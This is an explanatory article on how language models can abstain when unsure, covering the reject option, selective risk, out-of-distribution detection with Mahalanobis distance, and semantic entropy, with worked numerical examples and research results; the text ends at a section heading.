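# Abstention and Confidence-Based Refusal as a Defence Against Fabricated AI Outputs

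## Fabricated answers and the option not to answer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting the next word, and some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible statement that a model makes up and presents as fact a hallucination, or fabricated output. One defence is abstention, in which the system declines to answer, for instance with "I don't know", when a question looks unlike its training data or when some measure of its confidence is low. This works well only if the measure separates correct answers from fabricated ones without rejecting too many correct ones.

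On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 said the letters can mean different things and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for film and television production, or PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program described in *Building pangenome graphs* (2023). A careful person who did not recognise the letters would have said so or asked where they came from.

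Training and testing tend to reward models for guessing rather than admitting ignorance. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI nevertheless rejects the view that fabrications are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is true in a trivial sense, since a model that declines every question fabricates nothing, but nobody would use such a model. The practical question is how much fabrication a system can avoid while still answering most of what people ask.

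### Abstention and safety refusal

Chatbots decline requests for largely unrelated reasons. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, and look for reasons to abstain in the query itself, the model's knowledge and human values. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote matched pairs of requests that illustrate the differences. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and specifying "the 2006 film" removes the ambiguity. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" has no answer because the novel is invented, but the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. In their third case, a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, a model may have all the information it needs but decline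 because of what the user might do with it.

Declining the lock-picking request is a safety refusal. It offers no protection against fabrication, since the withheld text may be accurate. For the problem of invented answers, the useful sense of abstention is narrower. The model declines because the answer is unknown or because the question does not determine one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point out that the two kinds of refusal produce similar replies on different grounds, and they found that the processes inside the models overlap but are not the same. Counting the replies that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" is therefore a poor way to learn how a model handles the limits of its knowledge.

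Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that include a tentative answer after a disclaimer that the model cannot answer. Experimenters decide how to count these replies by searching for key phrases or by having a person or another model judge them.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than language models. Designers of pattern-recognition systems called it the reject option. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, C. K. Chow (1970) described the optimal rule for using it and the general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

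A scoring game is enough to derive the rule. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, then giving it earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays only when this expression is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

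p > L / (1 + L).

With an error penalty of L = 1, an error cancels one right answer and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. With L = 3 it is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. With no penalty, the threshold drops to zero and the best policy is to guess every time, as in a school exam that deducts no marks for mistakes. The right value of L depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. They also note that a penalty of L leads to the same decisions as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. For example, if abstaining earns three quarters of a point and errors carry no penalty, one should answer only when more than 75% sure, as with L = 3.

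Often nobody can put a price on an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's formulation with two that need no price. A designer can fix the highest error rate that is acceptable among the answers given, and then answer as many questions as possible within it. Or the designer can fix the share of questions that the system must answer and make the errors among those as few as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all of these goals lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to order the inputs by expected loss and stop answering beyond a cut-off point. Only the place of the cut changes. (Where several inputs tie exactly at the cut, the system may have to accept some of them at random.)

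Chow's rule assumes that the system has p, the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Much of the work on language models since then has been, in effect, a search for a better estimate of p.

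### Measuring a system that may decline

In selective prediction, a system answers only if a confidence score passes a threshold. The score can be any number meant to rank answers from likely right to likely wrong. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong. The table uses an example of ten answers with confidences .95, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60, .50, .40, .30 and .20, where the third, sixth, eighth, ninth and tenth are wrong. It shows coverage and selective risk at four settings, along with the points that the system would earn under three error penalties.

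| Answer at or above | Given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 3 | Points, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0 | −10 | −40 |
| .50 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% | 3 | −1 | −13 |
| .75 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| .90 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A threshold of .75 halves the risk, from 50% to 25%, and rejects four of the five wrong answers. It also rejects the correct answers at .70 and .50. This is over-abstention, which means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. The wrong answer at .85 is still accepted. It is a confident fabrication, the kind of error that this defence handles worst. A threshold high enough to exclude it would leave the system answering only two questions in ten.

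For L = 3, Chow's rule sets the threshold at exactly .75. At that threshold the system scores zero, the same as if it had answered nothing, because its one error cancels three right answers. A threshold of .90 would have earned 2 points. Ten answers are too few to prove anything, but the cause is general, because the rule assumes that confidence scores match accuracy. Here the four accepted answers had an average confidence of .875, but only three were right.

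Real systems can combine low coverage with high risk. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of them, and o4-mini answered 97.4%. From their counts of right and wrong answers, selective risk comes to about 57% for GPT-5-mini and 79% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini avoided many errors by not answering nearly two thirds of the questions, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

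Coverage and risk change with the threshold, so researchers also want one number for the score itself. They usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ten answers above, five right and five wrong, form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answers at .95 and .90 score higher than all five wrong ones, those at .80 and .70 score higher than four each, and the one at .50 scores higher than three. The right answer therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

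Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. The ten answers have an average confidence of .62, but only half of them are right, so the scores are too high overall. Halving every score would keep the answers in the same order, so all 25 comparisons would come out as before and AUROC would remain 0.84. But the average confidence would fall to .31, well below the share of right answers, and a threshold of .75 would reject every answer. Lowering the threshold to .375 would accept the same four answers as before.

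How much calibration matters depends on how the designer sets the threshold. A designer who has questions with known answers can adjust the threshold until the error rate is acceptable, which requires only a good ranking. Franc and colleagues showed formally that a score that correctly orders inputs by expected loss is enough to build the best strategy. A designer who instead sets the threshold directly at L/(1 + L) needs calibrated probabilities.

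Neither property measures fabrication directly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong every time but perfectly calibrated, because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the softmax baseline

The simplest source of a confidence score is the model's own output. An image classifier computes a raw number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took the largest share as the score. They used it to detect a classifier's mistakes on ordinary test data and to detect inputs unlike the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the name out-of-distribution (OOD) detection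 for the second task. The score ranked examples well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting the mistakes of a handwritten-digit classifier and 0.95 for separating the kind of small colour photographs another classifier was trained on from images of scenes. However, the scores were misleading as probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, which magnify small differences, so raw values of 4, 1 and 0 give the leading class a share of 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, the largest share averaged 91%. AUROC for the noise was still 0.90 because real digits tended to score even higher.

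The baseline did worst on inputs that were only slightly unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word by its part of speech, then tested it on text from weblogs. Its average score there was 93%, and AUROC fell to 0.61, not far above chance. Unfamiliar inputs also don't always lead to errors. A model can answer an unusual question correctly, and a detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs will miss the model's mistakes on ordinary questions.

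### Why free text is harder

A digit classifier chooses from ten options, so its whole belief that an image shows a seven sits in one number. A language model has no list of possible answers. It assigns a probability to each successive word (strictly to tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and the probability of a complete answer is the product:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

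The product of the word probabilities depends on the wording of an answer as well as the model's confidence in the fact. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives 40% to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris", 20% to "The capital is Paris" and 10% to "Lyon". It has put 90% on the right fact, but no single answer gets more than 40%. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes this situation, in which a model has the answer but its output varies because several phrasings are equally correct. Longer answers also tend to get a lower product. Ten words with a probability of 90% each multiply to 35%, even though the model was fairly confident of every word.

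Averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer removes the effect of length, but it can make a fabricated answer look too confident. In "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy", for example, the opening words only repeat the question, so a model can give them a high probability whatever comes next. The model's uncertainty is concentrated in the few words that make the claim, and averaging those with the rest understates it.

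Even if a score ignored wording altogether, a low value could reflect uncertainty from the model's ignorance, which researchers call epistemic, or from the question itself, which they call aleatoric. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates the latter with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not name a sport. A model with full records of every league would still have many candidates, so the sensible reply is to ask which championship the user means. The PGGB question raises both problems. A model that never encountered the letters in training should abstain, while one that had encountered both the film guild and the genomics program should mention both or ask for context.

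Ambiguity makes uncertainty scores less reliable for their usual purpose, predicting errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that a method that treats all uncertainty alike will predict a high chance of error on an ambiguous question simply because the model's output is spread over several readings.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 539 questions in three forms that call for different responses, and human annotators checked the rewrites. The first form has a single correct answer, so a model that doesn't know it should abstain or look it up. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," so a model that knows several can give any of them with confidence. The third replaces a key detail with something vague, so that nobody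 could answer without asking for clarification, and the researchers marked a model right only if it asked.

They then tested 16 ways of computing a score on five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1. They rated each method on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting the worst answers first. On clear questions with one correct answer, the probability of the generated text reached 0.58. It fell to 0.42 on questions with several valid answers, and to 0.44 when they mixed vague questions with the clear ones. Asking the model to state its own confidence did slightly better on clear questions, at 0.61, but fell to 0.26 on questions with several valid answers. All 16 methods did worse in both of these settings than on clear questions alone.

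## A summarisation model that rejects unfamiliar text

The scores described so far come mostly from the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. Another approach measures whether a text resembles the model's training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tried this on a summariser and a translator in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. The summariser had been trained on BBC news articles, and a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but unrelated to the story.

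To build the summariser, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the language model PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They tested it on five other collections. Two of these were also news, one from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and the other, Newsroom, from 38 major publications. The other three were further from the BBC's style: personal stories from Reddit, and two sets of casual conversations named ForumSum and SAMSum. They trained the translator on English–French sentence pairs released for a 2015 translation competition, and tested it on material that included news, online discussions of news, legal and medical texts, the Koran, IT documents, subtitles and untidy Reddit comments.

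### Why perplexity misses unfamiliar text

The obvious baseline was perplexity, the counterpart for text of the softmax score. It turns the average log probability of the T tokens in an output into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | input, earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 50% and 10 if every token had a probability of 10%, so low perplexity means high confidence. AUROC here measures how well a score separates texts in another collection from familiar ones, and chance is 0.5. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance, because the summariser was typically more confident on these articles than on the BBC's. For the translator, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.343 on IT documents to 0.657 on the Koran.

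Perplexity works poorly here partly because it measures how probable the output is, and the system picked that output for being probable. A stock sentence like the copyright notice can have a high probability whatever the article is about. Averaging perplexity over ten runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each, raised AUROC on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles only to 0.497 and took ten times as much computation.

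There is also a theoretical reason to distrust perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They proved that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model gets wrong. (The proof covers models that meet certain mathematical conditions.)

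### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren and colleagues' alternative uses the numbers inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Averaging the vectors for all the tokens of an article gives a single vector for the whole text, its embedding. Ren and colleagues computed embeddings for 10,000 BBC articles and fitted a Gaussian to them, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new text x lies from that curve's centre:

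MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

μ is the mean of the embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. If an embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to (x − mean)² / variance. A deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar texts vary a lot.

Ren and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to 10,000 pages from C4, a large collection of English web text, as a background. Their main score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the difference between the two:

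RMD(x) = MD from in-domain text − MD from background text.

A positive score suggests that the text is unfamiliar, and a negative score suggests that it belongs with the training data. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the in-domain texts have mean 0 and variance 1, and the background texts have mean 2 and variance 4. A text at 3 has an in-domain distance of 3² = 9 and a background distance of (3 − 2)²/4 = 0.25. Its score is 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so a system with a cut-off at zero rejects it. A text at 0.5 scores 0.25 − 0.5625, or about −0.31, so the system keeps it.

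Texts at −1 and 1 show the effect of the subtraction more clearly. Both have an in-domain distance of 1, so the plain Mahalanobis distance does not separate them. Subtracting their background distances of 2.25 and 0.25 gives scores of −1.25 and 0.75. The system rejects only the text at 1, because it lies on the side where general web text is common.

The same calculation works on outputs, with the in-domain Gaussian fitted to human-written summaries of BBC articles and the background Gaussian fitted to the model's own summaries of web pages. The model's summaries may already contain the faults that unfamiliar input causes, which makes the two sets easier to tell apart. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate in-domain embeddings from background ones. The table gives AUROC for the summariser. The second row is a baseline in which a separate model checks whether the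 article supports the summary.

| Score | CNN/*Daily Mail* | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Support from the article | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Plain distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
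| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Even plain distance did well on Reddit stories and conversations, and comparing it with the background distance mattered most for news from other publishers. The classifier had the highest AUROC on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but its scores for other news and casual conversation largely overlapped. Relative distance gave other news scores between those of BBC articles and conversations, which is more useful if a system should still summarise news from other publishers.

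Relative distance for the input had an AUROC between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of the translator's nine test sets. On the ninth, legal text, the AUROC was 0.389. The legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the translator translated it better than anything else, so accepting it was the right decision.

### Deciding which outputs to withhold

A system that rejected all unfamiliar text would discard many good outputs. Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections. The average ratings, out of 1, were 0.70 for the BBC, 0.62 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for SAMSum. The CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries were nearly as good as the BBC ones, although the detector could easily tell the articles apart. The translation model scored higher on unfamiliar news from 2014 than on in-domain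 text (0.731 against 0.674 on an automatic quality measure), although the detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.798.

Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score predicted quality. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between perplexity and the human ratings, τ was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on SAMSum. For the output's relative distance, τ was only 0.053 on BBC articles but 0.385 on all four collections together, compared with 0.300 for perplexity.

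Since the two scores fail in different cases, Ren and colleagues combined them. The simpler of their two methods converts each output's perplexity and distance into percentiles among all outputs, then adds the two. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110, and one at the 60th and 30th gets 90. The system therefore withholds the first summary before the second, even though the model was more confident in the first. On the four collections together, this sum had a τ of 0.415 and a linear regression on the same scores had 0.422. The separate model that checks summaries against articles, which takes much more computation, had 0.381.

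Ren and colleagues then withheld a growing share of the summaries, starting with the worst scores. The system withheld summaries of SAMSum conversations and Reddit stories first, and kept all those of BBC, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles until it had withheld about 30% of the total. Ranking by the combined score left better summaries than ranking by either score alone at almost every level of coverage. For translation, distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of outputs.

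These results are limited evidence about fabrication. The crowd workers gave a single mark for informativeness, faithfulness and fluency, so a dull summary and an invented one could score the same. Distance also worked mainly by separating texts by source. Input distance had a τ of 0.336 across all four collections, but between −0.033 and 0.017 within the BBC, CNN/*Daily Mail* and Reddit sets. It gave almost no help in telling accurate summaries of BBC articles from inaccurate ones.

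Methods for detecting unfamiliar text have continued to improve. *AP-OOD* (2026), for example, uses information from individual tokens and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. But better detection reduces fabrication only if fabrications come from unfamiliar text or look unusual themselves.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as false

A fabrication can draw on a real association that a model learned in training. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of Honolulu because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared such errors with guesses that have little connection to the person in the question. They gave two open models 12,293 facts to complete. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the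 name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name.

On Llama 3 8B, five detectors separated unconnected guesses from correct answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, but for errors driven by association the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.69. The best detector was a classifier that Cheang and colleagues trained on the model's internal vectors. The probability of the answer did no better than chance, at 0.49. The way they sorted the errors explains some of the gap between the two error types. However, a detector that used only the subject's Wikipedia page views, which played no part in the sorting, also fell from 0.87 to 0.48. Association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed, so a filter for unfamiliar topics would miss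 most of these errors.

Conversely, an accurate report of a discovery made last week is unfamiliar to a model that finished training last year, and a distance score cannot distinguish it from a report of an invented discovery.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance is not even a reliable measure of unfamiliarity. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn others. They trained one on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal vectors for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger image classifiers, keeping only the most useful dimensions of the vectors raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those dimensions required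 examples of the unfamiliar images, and the dimensions that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

Uncertainty has a similar problem, because a photograph that shows several objects can leave a classifier unsure which label to give even if it comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold on uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of examples from two other data sets. One of those sets poses the same task, so accepting its examples is not always a mistake. Most of their evidence comes from images, but the argument applies to any model that learns only what its task requires.

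Ren and colleagues' use of background text partly addresses this criticism. Li and colleagues explain that deciding whether an input comes from another source requires comparing its probability under that source with its probability under the training data. Relative Mahalanobis distance makes this comparison, because the difference between two Mahalanobis distances is, up to constants, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities when both distributions are Gaussian. But the comparison helps only if the background text resembles the unfamiliar text that people submit.

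Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third, "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Damaging text is an easy way to create "unseen" examples for a language model. Kanber (2025), in *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, added an "abstain" token to the vocabulary of a small question-answering model and trained the model to output it when the supplied passage was scrambled. With 10% of the passages corrupted, the model abstained on 89% of nonsense questions and 3.2% of genuine ones, while its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.0%. In a test with an even simpler network, the method eliminated confident errors on items absent from training. It also made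 the network abstain on 45% of facts it had seen only once, all of which the ordinary version got right. Nonsense is much easier to spot than a sensible question about an obscure person, which is the kind of example researchers use to fine-tune chatbots to say "I don't know".

### Learning from correct examples alone

Ren and colleagues' detector learned from good summaries and general text, without any examples marked as false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether any detector could find fabrications after seeing only correct statements. In their mathematical model, a "world" is a set of true statements, and the detector has a list of possible worlds that doesn't identify the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary picks, and every true statement eventually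 appears. It can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each example, it outputs an answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the same examples are enough to work out which world is real. E. Mark Gold studied that second problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that few lists of worlds allow a solution.

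An example modelled on Gold's argument shows the difficulty. Let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 up. In world 1 only the number 1 is true, in world 2 only 1 and 2 are true, and so on, and in the last world every number is true. The language model produces every number, so it fabricates in every world except the last. The adversary starts by showing the number 1 repeatedly. The detector must eventually flag the model, because world 1 may be the real one. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector flags the model again, then 3, and so on forever. Every number appears, so the real world is the last one, and the detector has flagged the model infinitely many times even though it never fabricated anything.

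Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which world i contains the multiples of i. If the even numbers are the true statements, a model that produces multiples of 4 is sound and one that produces multiples of 3 is not. They state that no detector can work for this list of worlds, but this is wrong, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the i of the right world. The theorem does not depend on the illustration.

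Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It can then flag the model as soon as it finds a false statement that the model would produce. If the model fabricates anything, the detector will eventually find such a statement, and if not, it will never flag the model. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable list of worlds.

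This guarantee is weak in practice. It sets no limit on how long "sooner or later" can be, and it concerns whether a model ever fabricates rather than whether a particular answer is false. The former is already known for every chatbot. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. Labels also help little when the detector cannot easily distinguish true answers from false ones. Cheang and colleagues gave their classifiers 1,000 labelled association-driven errors, and the best AUROC was still 0.69.

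### Newer tests on language models

Several groups have since applied OOD methods directly to fabrication. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, draw a parallel between the two problems and treat detection as a statistical hypothesis test. The best results come from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, who treat the choice of each next token as a classification with the whole vocabulary as the classes. The last layer of a language model holds a weight vector for each token and uses it to compute that token's raw score. One of their methods estimates how far the model's internal vector would have to move before another token c overtook the leading one:

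distance to c = (leading token's score − c's score) / distance between their weight vectors.

If the leading token is ahead by 2, the distance is 0.5 when the weight vectors are 4 apart and 2 when they are 1 apart. After adjusting for scale, Liu and colleagues average these distances over the likeliest alternatives and then over every step of the answer. A low average means the model often came close to choosing a different token.

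With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, this method had AUROCs of 0.69 on commonsense questions and 0.76 on each of two sets of maths problems, compared with 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. It also outperformed three methods that compare several answers to the same question, although those had only three answers to compare. It added about 2% to the time needed to generate each token. Liu and colleagues count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even an arithmetic slip, and they note that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with answers of only a few tokens. This matters because many fabrications occur in short factual answers.

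The method has also become less of a test for unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues compared each text with examples of the training data, but Liu and colleagues use only the weights of the model's last layer, and their score is closer to a measure of confidence.

The original distances have done badly at finding fabrications. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks and three small chat models from 2023. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. They suggest that fabricated answers need not look unusual, because they come from the same model as accurate ones. The choice of layer may also have mattered. Ren and colleagues used the final layers of their models, but *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty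 Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research suggesting that middle layers may work better in chatbots.

One of Agnimo and colleagues' tasks was close to Ren and colleagues' original setting. A model had to write summaries and other texts based on supplied material, and human annotators marked unsupported passages. For Llama 2 13B, the best predictor of an unsupported passage was the length of the output, with an AUROC of 0.75. Such passages appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth.

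Internal vectors may also add little to the information already in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from output information alone, then added the internal vectors. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

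## Asking again and measuring disagreement: semantic entropy

A language model picks each word partly at random, so a model that invents an answer will often give a different one when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and two colleagues at Oxford used this variation to build a confidence score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In one of their examples, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. With the same instructions, it sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it depends on an irrelevant detail, such as the seed of a random number generator.

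Unlike the distance scores in the last section, this approach needs no sample of the training data. It also needs no labelled errors.

### From wordings to meanings

The system first asks the model the same question ten times with plenty of randomness in its choice of words, and once with the randomness turned nearly off. Farquhar and colleagues graded the low-randomness answer and used the other ten only to decide whether to trust it.

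Next, the system groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as replies to "What is the capital of France?" The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to check for entailment. The system compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

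The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x).

Here x is the question, c runs over the groups, and P(c | x) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates this probability by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. A "discrete" version counts the answers in each group instead, so it also works with chatbots that do not reveal their probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well.

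Suppose eight of the ten answers agree and the other two each say something different. The discrete version gives

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.64 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. A split of 3, 3, 2 and 2 gives 1.37, and ten different answers give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are false.

Grouping answers by meaning solves the problem of the model that split "Paris" between three wordings. Those wordings had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and "Lyon" had 10%. The entropy of the four answers is 1.28, which suggests real doubt. Merging the three wordings of "Paris" leaves groups of 90% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

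Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, because some questions have several right answers. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model might answer "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. The entropy is then 0.69, higher than for the 8, 1 and 1 split. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

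### Tests on short answers and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school maths problems (SVAMP). They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Six open chat models from 2023, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, answered 400 questions from each set in full sentences. The researchers then used GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

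Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact wordings. A method called P(True), in which the model is prompted with its own sampled answers to classify the main one as true or false, averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors and labelled examples averaged 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so its disadvantage might shrink.

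These figures count every wrong answer as an error the method should detect, including common misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats every time. Semantic entropy can't detect those, so the figures probably understate how well it detects confabulations. Because it still beat methods that can in principle detect both kinds of error, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations made up a large part of the models' mistakes.

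The grouping step can introduce errors. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the system put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra stage, because a biography makes many claims and a second attempt may simply cover other parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The system then:

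- split each biography into separate factual claims, 150 in all, of which people judged 45 to be false;
- wrote six questions for each claim that the claim might answer;
- asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim;
- averaged the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the system set the entropy to its maximum. This score ranked true claims above false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Once the 20% of claims with the worst scores had been rejected, however, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

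### What it costs, and cheaper substitutes

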